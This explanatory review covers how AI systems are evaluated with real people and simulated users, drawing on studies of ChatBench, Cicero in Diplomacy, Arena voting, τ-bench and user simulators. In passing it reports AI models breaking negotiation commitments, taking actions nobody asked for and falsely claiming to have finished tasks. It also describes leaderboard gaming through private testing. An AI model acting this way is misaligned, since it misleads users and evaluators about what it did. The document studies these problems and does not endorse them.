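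Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of them and a wrong answer in 21%. In the other 36%, it gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. Most failures therefore happened before the person received a correct answer. In the medical trial, at least as much accuracy was lost after that point as before it, possibly because those participants had no list of options to check a suggestion against.

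People talking with a model also sometimes correctly answered questions that the model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had supplied the answer, apparently because the person's wording worked better than the benchmark's. When participants tried a question before using the chatbot, it helped correct 54% of their wrong answers and turned only 10% of their right answers into wrong ones.

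ChatBench's results are therefore more favourable to chatbots than the medical trial's, but the control conditions were different. Chang and colleagues told people working alone to use no outside tools, whereas Bean and colleagues let their control group search the web. Chatbots could be much more helpful than no tools at all but no more helpful than a search engine.

Chang and colleagues also tried to replace the people with a simulated user. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations from 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make, and its accuracy on each question correlated with people's at about 0.4. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama. But Llama's accuracy when asked the questions directly, without any user, correlated with people's at 0.61, so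 the simulator added very little in that case.

### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading people

Researchers can check whether medical advice and answers to maths questions are correct. Success in a negotiation depends on what other people decide to do, so winning seems a better test of communication. In the board game Diplomacy, a well-known example, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate privately, form and break alliances, and then submit their moves, with no obligation to keep their promises.

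Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, combined a planning program with a language model that wrote messages to fit the planned moves. In an online league against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Many reports presented this as evidence that an AI had learned to negotiate.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested that conclusion in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally strong, it would have won about 14 games, and 20 or more wins would have been very unlikely. The short ten-minute turns may have helped Cicero, since a program can consider moves and write to six opponents much faster than a person can.

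To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and they read Cicero's plans from its records. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and hadn't planned it beforehand. People and Cicero each made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
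| --- | --- | --- |
| people | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as likely to follow another person's suggestion as one from Cicero. The exact rates are uncertain. A program identified the suggestions, and about one in five of the successes it found was false. People also made only around 180 attempts to persuade each other.

Cicero's success rate may have been lower partly because players rejected suggestions they believed came from a computer. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players beforehand that a computer was taking part, and by the end of a game most could tell which opponents were Cicero. Meta had not warned the league's players, so Cicero could have been more persuasive there.

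Players' suspicions didn't match Cicero's behaviour. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies but only 7.1% of other people's. Yet Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke them in 1.2% of messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. The program that detected broken commitments was wrong about half the time, so the small differences between these rates are only suggestive. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people, and they seem to have been less likely to treat it as a possible ally.

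Cicero won even though it persuaded people less often, and its strength seems to come mainly from planning its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied whether three of the seven copies wrote normally, discussed only moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, while playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

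Like other self-play experiments, this one may understate how much sensible messages matter with human opponents, because copies of Cicero may ignore nonsense that would make a person suspicious. Nobody has shown that Cicero would have done as well in the league if it had sent random messages.

Unlike the partners in Iconary or the basket task, Diplomacy players don't win together, so a player with good enough tactics can win without being understood or trusted.

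### Votes between two answers

In the largest public test of AI with live users, models win by users' votes. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and says it now has tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

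Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

leaving out ties. In the overall ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and another Gemini model shared 18th place with 1490. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader to the seventh-placed model 53% of the time and to the one in 18th place 55% of the time. A difference of many places can thus mean that people prefer one model only slightly more often.

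A vote shows which answer someone preferred, not whether either answer helped them reach a goal. Arena doesn't record what the person needed, and often the person can't check the answer either. The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from a model's suggestions. If they had voted between two diagnoses, their votes would have been weak evidence of which was right.

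For many requests, such as a birthday poem, the better response is largely the one the user prefers. Voters also ask their own questions, and their votes can capture qualities such as clarity that a count of correct answers would miss.

The ranking has drawn criticism even as a measure of preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on the platform and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

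Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If Meta's 27 versions had the same true rating and each measured rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. In the ranking of November 2026, 10 points separated third place from seventh. In practice, some versions would be better than others, so luck would account for only part of the winner's lead. New votes after the release would gradually correct the error.

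*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in access to data from the platform, estimating that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. A company can use this data to train its models for the kinds of requests made there and the answers that do well. In the paper's experiments, even limited extra data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the platform. The researchers concluded that companies were adapting models to Arena rather than improving their general quality. If so, the models are learning the preferences of Arena's voters, much as an agent can learn the habits of its training partner.

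Arena has since become a large business, raising $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Since September 2025 it has sold AI companies detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. In its funding announcement, Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that the field needs. Its customers now include the kinds of companies whose models it ranks, so outsiders have more reason to ask how it handles private tests and data.

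In addition to its preference rankings, Arena has a new ranking based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The last measure comes closer to showing whether a person got what they needed, since someone who doesn't check the work can easily vote for a model that falsely claims success.

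## Simulated users and human proxies as substitutes

The case for simulated users is strongest when a researcher has many models to compare. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had people work with language models on maths problems and on documents such as emails and blog posts. A maths conversation cost $5.33 and a document conversation $6.50, while either cost about 10 cents with a simulated user.

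People also rate the same model differently. When two people discussed the same writing topic with it, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and 41.9% of pairs differed by more than one point out of ten. A model that happens to get generous raters will look better than it is. A researcher can give a simulated user the same goal, knowledge and habits for every model, and use it again when a new model comes out.

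These advantages matter only if the simulated user is enough like a person. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients chose the right action far more often than real participants did, so they did not meet this condition.

### A shop with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which a language model works as a customer service agent for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent can read and change records in a database and has to follow a written policy. A second model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer and has instructions that the agent can't see.

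In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

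This check avoids the main problem with word overlap because it accepts any wording that leads to the right records. But it requires every task to have exactly one right outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those the model rarely or never solved. *τ-bench* has since been revised, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on it, reports that *τ-bench* still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single right outcome. The check can also pass an agent that broke the rules, for instance by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

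Cheap repetition makes it possible to measure reliability. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 0.61⁸, or 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Measuring this with people would take eight newcomers for every task and every model, because anyone repeating a task would know what was coming.

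### Simulated users with profiles

Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users rate models as people do. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models, none of them current, and had people rate the models from 1 to 10. They then had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks and a separate copy of GPT-4o rate the models' performance.

Some simulated users had only a basic prompt. Others also had a profile describing the habits of the person they replaced, such as message length and how often that person asked for explanations. For documents, the best profile also included what the person knew and wanted. The table shows rank correlations between the two sets of ratings, first across 27 groups (each model at each difficulty level or with each type of document) and then across the nine models.

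| Simulated user | Maths, 27 groups | Maths, 9 models | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| basic prompt | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| best profile | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 groups, where profiles clearly helped, but someone choosing a model would care more about the nine-model results. Even the basic simulated user ranked the models almost as people did for maths, but neither it nor the version with profiles came close to matching people's rankings for documents.

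The document result is weaker evidence against simulated users than it seems, because people gave seven of the nine models average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking to match. An ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the ratings as well as their order, was 0.93 for the simulated users with profiles, probably because they and the people both rated one model, Phi-3 Medium, far below the rest. This suggests that simulated users can identify a bad model, but it is little evidence that they can rank several good ones.

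The profiles may also have made the agreement look better than it would be for a new model, because each profile came from the conversation whose rating the simulated user was supposed to reproduce. A student who got nowhere with a poor tutor might have seemed terse and unsure, and the simulated student would have behaved the same way from the start. Dou and colleagues later used one fixed set of profiles to compare 18 models, which avoids this problem, but people had rated only some of those models.

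Simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message without a profile and 24 with the best profile, compared with 16 for real students. But Dou and colleagues found that the versions of the simulator with the most human-like messages did not always agree best with people's ratings.

Training may produce better raters than prompting. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators agreed more closely with human ratings of the *SimulatorArena* conversations than prompted simulators did. People had already held those conversations, so the result doesn't show how well the trained simulators would converse themselves.

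### The same customer service tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in *τ-bench* with real people. They recruited 451 US adults and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same agent with 31 simulated customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching up to 77.8%. The table compares the messages people wrote with those GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

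| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| changing approach or asking for something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the human playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account at first, and the person took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

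In another case, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show which habits raised the success rate. In a small test on 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human customers, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human customers' 6%. The simulated customer also predicted the agent's success with people less accurately than before.

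A lower success rate isn't proof of realism either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which models trained on real users' messages made AI assistants look substantially worse, exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulated users had hidden. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, where all four such models gave success rates below the rate with human users, the researchers attribute this mainly to the models' trouble following the role instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

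The success rate with human participants is also imperfect, because the participants were playing a role and a language model screened out those who played it badly. The screening probably raised the rate, since careless customers are harder to help.

More importantly, people in Zhou and colleagues' study used only one agent. If every agent did 10 points better with simulated customers than with people, the simulated success rates would all be too high, but the ranking would be right. The results show that simulated customers can overstate how often an agent will succeed, but not that they would lead a company to choose the wrong agent.

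### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and the ratings each group gives the agent.

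For each behaviour, if its rate is M for the simulated customer and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages, and people were polite in 15.3%. Dividing twice the human rate by the sum of the two rates and multiplying by 100 gives GPT-4o a score of 48 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3). For short messages, its score is only 7.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. About 7 points of the 16.7-point gap come from communication style, which includes how often the customer uses dashes. Less than 1 point comes from the agent's success rates.

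The index is therefore a poor guide for someone who only wants to predict success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the success rates measured with people as closely as one group of people reproduced another's, but its index was 60.3, among the lowest. This is a good reason to report the parts of the index separately, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

### When the database and the customer disagree

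After each conversation, people said whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success about as often when the conversation failed the database check as when it passed. They called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed, and called it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Customers can misjudge whether the agent succeeded. Someone who hears that a flight is booked can't see that the agent charged the wrong card. The database check also counts a correct refusal as a success, even though the customer leaves without what they asked for. When people said that the agent had refused because of a policy, the conversation passed the check 81% of the time. Faults in the tasks may explain other disagreements between customers and the check.

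A shop would need both the check and the verdict because they measure different things. A customer who wrongly believes the return went through will come back, and one who wrongly believes it failed may try again and cause a second mistake.

Simulated customers can't easily replace human judgment. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete but rated the experience much higher. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%.

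### Changing only the simulated customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range is almost 9 points. In Yao and colleagues' original results for the shop, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by only 3.5 points. Two research teams who tested the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore easily report scores that differ by more than the scores of these two models. Each rate is an average of only three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so part of the range is noise.

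Seshadri and colleagues also had people from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping customers who leave something out.

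### Working through the calibration error

To compare simulated and human customers across easy and hard tasks, Seshadri and colleagues first ran the tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They chose three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that always succeeded. This gives six levels, with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The calibration error is

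Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations at the level where it had never succeeded in simulation. At the level where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in 39.0%, a gap of 21.0 points. If the six levels have equal weight, the gaps at these two levels contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6, or 8.6 points, to the total error of 15.1.

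The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. The calibration error is larger because an underestimate at one level doesn't cancel an overestimate at another.

Some of this error could come from sorting the tasks by only five runs, since a task that fails or succeeds all five times may not always do so. If the simulated customers were perfect, every task would have the same true success rate with them as with people. If these true rates were also spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average true rate among tasks with k successes in five runs would be (k + 1) / 7.

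| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate | Average true rate | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 |

The average gap is 8.6 points even though the simulated customers are perfect. With only three tasks per level, chance differences between the tasks raise the expected error to about 11 points. Noise could therefore account for most of the measured 15.1 points. It would account for less if most tasks almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

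If success rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the same prompt would be expected to change the level of 11 of the 18 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues found the same number of changes when they told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt, but it also fits the assumption of an even spread, with no effect from the prompt.

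At the hardest level, people's success rate was 30.8%, about twice the 14% that noise would produce on average. At the 60% level, it was 39.0%, compared with the 57% expected from noise. These gaps probably reflect some real difference between people and the simulated customer, although each is based on three tasks.

A simple remedy is to sort the tasks using one set of runs and measure the simulated success rate using another. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulated customers, so luck in a few runs mattered much less.

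### Differences between groups of users

All of Seshadri and colleagues' participants drew from the same 18 tasks, so sorting noise can't easily explain differences between groups of people. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34, while the US groups included older adults.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
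| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were not significant.

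The study can't establish that dialect itself caused the difference, because the speakers of Standard American English were White and the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black. Message length and politeness don't explain the difference, since both were about the same in the two groups. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2%).

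To represent each group separately, Seshadri and colleagues tried giving the simulated customer a typical name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants after the equivalent change. The researchers sorted the tasks again after each change, so both shifts could be largely noise.

Testing with a single simulated customer could also miss that an agent works worse for some people. If two agents have the same success rate in simulation but one has much more trouble with a particular group, only tests with members of that group are likely to reveal the difference.

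### Planting faults in simulated users

Many researchers now publish scores for how realistic their simulated users are. A study of November 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Arena tests whether such scores would reveal a bad one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, started from real sessions in which people and AI agents had made things such as web apps, games and designs. A simulated user received a profile of the original person and repeated the session with a new agent. The researchers then planted one of ten faults in the simulated user:

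- It favoured one agent, or it stayed critical because the original person had been dissatisfied with a different agent.
- It approved broken work, stopped too early, or revealed all its requirements at the start.
- It pursued a different goal, dropped requirements, wrote in another style, switched languages, or debugged the agent's work for it.

A test suite counted as catching a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the faulty simulated user than for an unaltered one. The suites from *SimulatorArena* and SWE-Together, a 2026 coding benchmark, each caught six faults. The suite from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, caught five. None of the three caught favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The suites' combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for unaltered ones.

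These suites mostly measure whether a simulated user sounds natural and follows its instructions. In *VISTA*, for example, two graduate students judged whether messages were human-like, coherent and consistent with the user's goal. A simulated user can meet all three standards and still praise work that doesn't deserve it.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own suite, which caught all ten faults. They designed it with such failures in mind, so faults chosen by another team would be a harder test. The suite caught faults on average across conversations, but it was less reliable at identifying individual bad ones. With a cut-off that let through 5% of conversations with faults in the goal, requirements, style, language or role, its best-performing score accepted only 10% of the sound ones.

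The early-stopping fault shows how a realism score can mislead. Unaltered simulated users sent more messages than real people did, so stopping them early made their sessions look more human. This raised several of the new suite's scores, even though the simulated users were leaving before they had checked the work.

The researchers then used their suite to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. Ranking agreement measures how well a ranking of nine agents based on a simulated user's reactions matches the ranking based on real users' reactions. Group fidelity compares simulated and real users' overall patterns of behaviour. Session fidelity measures whether each simulated user keeps to the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

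| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Group fidelity | Session fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from *SimulatorArena* | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| the researchers' own, with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| the researchers' own, with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| the researchers' own, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| from τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench* | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

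The simulated user with the best ranking agreement was not the most faithful by either measure, but its lead in agreement was small. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported correlations imply that it put 30 of them in the right order, compared with 26 for the version with Sonnet 5.

The reference ranking isn't fully independent either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, so any consistent error could affect both rankings in the same way and make them agree more.

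A simulated user can fail to distinguish two agents. In one example, the original person had asked for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

All eight researchers list Arena as an affiliation. Arena's business depends on people's votes and feedback, so it benefits if companies conclude that simulated users can't replace real ones. The study's results agree with those of Seshadri and colleagues and of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who list no affiliation with Arena, but other teams should repeat the fault tests.

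### Human proxies for Hanabi

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four human proxies for Hanabi, two for games with two players and two for games with three. They used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

The researchers first trained an imitator to predict a player's next action from the game so far. Imitation alone produced fragile players. When copies of the three-player imitators played together, they scored zero in 66% to 76% of games, because they often reached situations the recorded games didn't cover.

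They then let each imitator practise with copies of itself through reinforcement learning, while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The training minimised

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D,

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss and D measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's. If λ were 0, the agent would be free to develop private codes. If it were 1, the agent would have no reason to improve on the imitator. The resulting proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games and averaged between 20.9 and 23.0 points out of 25.

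Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the imitators. Most pairs did well, though some games failed completely.
- They tested the proxies on recorded games that the imitators had not trained on. In two-player games, the proxies' most probable action was the human one 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators.
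- They compared two habits, how often players gave hints and how much they knew about the cards they played. The proxies' figures were almost identical to people's.

The first check is partly circular, because each proxy began as an imitator and training kept it close to one. The other two are more independent, but they compare the proxies with people who were playing with other people, so they can't show what a person would do after a strange move by an AI. The bound on simulator error has the same weakness.

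The proxies stay on a server so nobody can train an agent to exploit their particular habits. Each team registers its experiment in advance, gets one set of 1,000 games, and can train on only 3,079 published human games.

A level 4 agent trained by Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 points with the two-player proxies, the best result among the methods that followed the challenge's limits. Other-Play scored 13.91. With Hu and colleagues' proxy in 2021, the two methods had scored 16.76 and 8.55. Off-Belief Learning led by seven or eight points in both tests, but each method's score differed by four or five points between them. The proxies seem more useful for comparing these methods than for predicting how many points a person would score with either.

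Even the ranking might not hold for other players. All the recorded games follow one community's system of conventions, and the published two-player games average 23.4 points, so the proxies represent skilled players with shared habits. A proxy responds to what happens during a game but doesn't learn from one game to the next, whereas people in Overcooked learned to work around a clumsy partner. A proxy also can't report frustration or a preference for a different partner, which people did in Siu and colleagues' study.

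Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires games with people. Such a test would need several agents of different quality, so that researchers could check whether people and proxies rank them in the same order. In the Overcooked kitchen that Biswas and colleagues studied, people and proxies ranked agents in different orders.

### A smaller check with people

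Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers first compare agents on many tasks with simulated users. People would then complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and the researchers would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Using several simulated users in the first step can show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but it can't replace testing with people, because the simulated users may share the same faults.

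Suppose a company wants to compare ten agents on 165 tasks. At Dou and colleagues' prices for document conversations, 1,650 simulated conversations would cost about $165, and the same number with people about $10,700. If people tested only three of the agents on 30 tasks each, the human part of the test would cost $585.

If people test only the three agents that simulated users ranked highest, the check can reveal that those three were in the wrong order, but not that the simulated users eliminated an agent people would have preferred. Including one lower-ranked agent would provide some protection. If it did better with people than the top-ranked agent, the company would have reason to doubt the rest of the ranking too.

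## Designing a fair comparison and knowing its limits

Thirty conversations per agent are enough to expose an agent that fails badly with people, but not to choose between two good ones. If one agent succeeds 65% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will score higher in about three out of ten such tests. More conversations reduce this risk, but they don't correct for one agent having better partners, easier items or more attempts, so researchers have to settle those conditions before testing begins.

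*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations, drawn mostly from medicine, psychology and economics. They concern trials that compare people with and without AI, but most also apply to comparisons between two AI partners. Nobody has yet checked whether following them improves studies.

### The claim, the players and the items

"Model A communicates better than model B" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that experienced Iconary players guessing phrases with unfamiliar words win more often within four drawings when A draws than when B does. The guidelines suggest a sentence template for such claims, which also includes the size of the effect and the period of the study. If a conclusion doesn't fit the template, it probably goes beyond the evidence.

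Who should play depends on the claim being tested. Experienced players give steadier results, but they are the wrong partners for a claim about first-time users. Researchers often choose partners by convenience instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. Most of the trials had recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

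A program should assign the model at random after the player has agreed to play and can no longer choose the item. A trial of AI coding tools by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, shows why this order matters. Software developers submitted their own tasks, and chance decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Although the assignment was random, the trial was therefore missing the tasks that AI would have helped with most.

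Chance can also give one model most of the skilled players, especially in a small study. For studies with fewer than 500 participants, the guidelines recommend grouping players by experience and assigning models in blocks within each group. Among beginners, for example, every block of four games could contain two with each model, in random order. All models should run over the same period, as they did in Iconary, because the people who sign up may change from week to week.

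Giving every model the same phrases prevents one from getting an easier set. But a player who has already seen a phrase may remember it, so each phrase should go to one player with model A and to a different player with model B. Even ten thousand games on 300 shared phrases test only those 300, which may not be representative.

### One player for every model, or separate groups

Each person can play with every model, or separate groups can play with one model each. The first design usually needs far fewer games, because a skilled player raises the scores of all the models. But in that design, earlier games can affect later ones.

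Suppose practice adds 6 percentage points to the win rate in the second half of a session. If everyone plays with model A first, model B gets all of this benefit. If half of the players start with model B, each model gains 3 points on average and the comparison is fair.

Balancing the order doesn't make the comparison fair if players learn different things from the two models. Suppose A and B would both win 60% of games with new players. People learn to draw more clearly by playing with A, which adds 6 points to their win rate in later games with B, but they learn nothing by playing with B. A then wins 60% in either position, while B wins 60% when it comes first and 66% when it comes second. B appears to be 3 points better only because half of its players had already learned from A.

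Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first half of each session, before anyone has met the other model. This discards half the data and loses the advantage of having the same players meet both models. Fukushima and colleagues give a similar warning about their comparison of people's Hanabi games with different AIs. Comparing a person with themselves removes stable differences in skill, but not the effects of learning or order.

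Separate groups are better for testing a claim about long-term cooperation. A player who has agreed on the description "leaping dancer" with one partner is likely to try it with the next, so the second partner doesn't start from scratch.

### Practice, turns, time and pay

A few practice games reduce learning during the test. The practice partner should not be one of the AIs being compared, because players would learn that AI's habits. If the claim is about first-time users, players should get no practice, or only an explanation of the rules. A cap on games per person, such as the ten-game limit in GuessWhich, keeps regular players from gaining much more experience than others.

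Researchers should also give both models the same budget of turns and time, fixed in advance. The table shows why, using results from Iconary. It gives the lead of top-quartile human guessers over TGuesser on out-of-domain phrases at several limits, calculated from Clark and colleagues' published win rates.

| Limit on guesses | Human lead (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.1 | −5.3 to 7.4 |
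| 10 | 7.7 | 1.2 to 14.2 |
| 15 | 4.4 | −2.0 to 10.7 |
| 20 | 4.6 | −1.7 to 10.9 |
| none | 1.0 | −5.2 to 7.2 |

The lead is significant only with a limit of ten guesses. Clark and colleagues had a good reason to use 20, since games between people rarely last longer. But a researcher who picked the limit afterwards could present the same games as a clear human win or practically a tie.

Whether a test should include response delay depends on the claim. If the claim is about a product, the test should include the delay because users will experience it. If the claim is about the quality of the messages, the program can hold every message until a fixed time has passed, so that a faster model gains no advantage. In a game with a clock, this choice can change which model wins, because the fixed delay helps a slow model that needs few turns.

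Pay affects how hard people try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that incentives can dramatically affect participants' performance. A flat fee per game rewards players for finishing quickly, even if they lose. A bonus for winning gives them a reason to keep trying with a difficult partner, but also a reason to cheat. Researchers should use the same pay scheme for every model.

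### What players know about their partner

When a study compares two AIs, the simplest solution is to tell all players that their partner is an AI. Comparing an AI with human partners is harder, because players may behave differently once they know they are playing with an AI.

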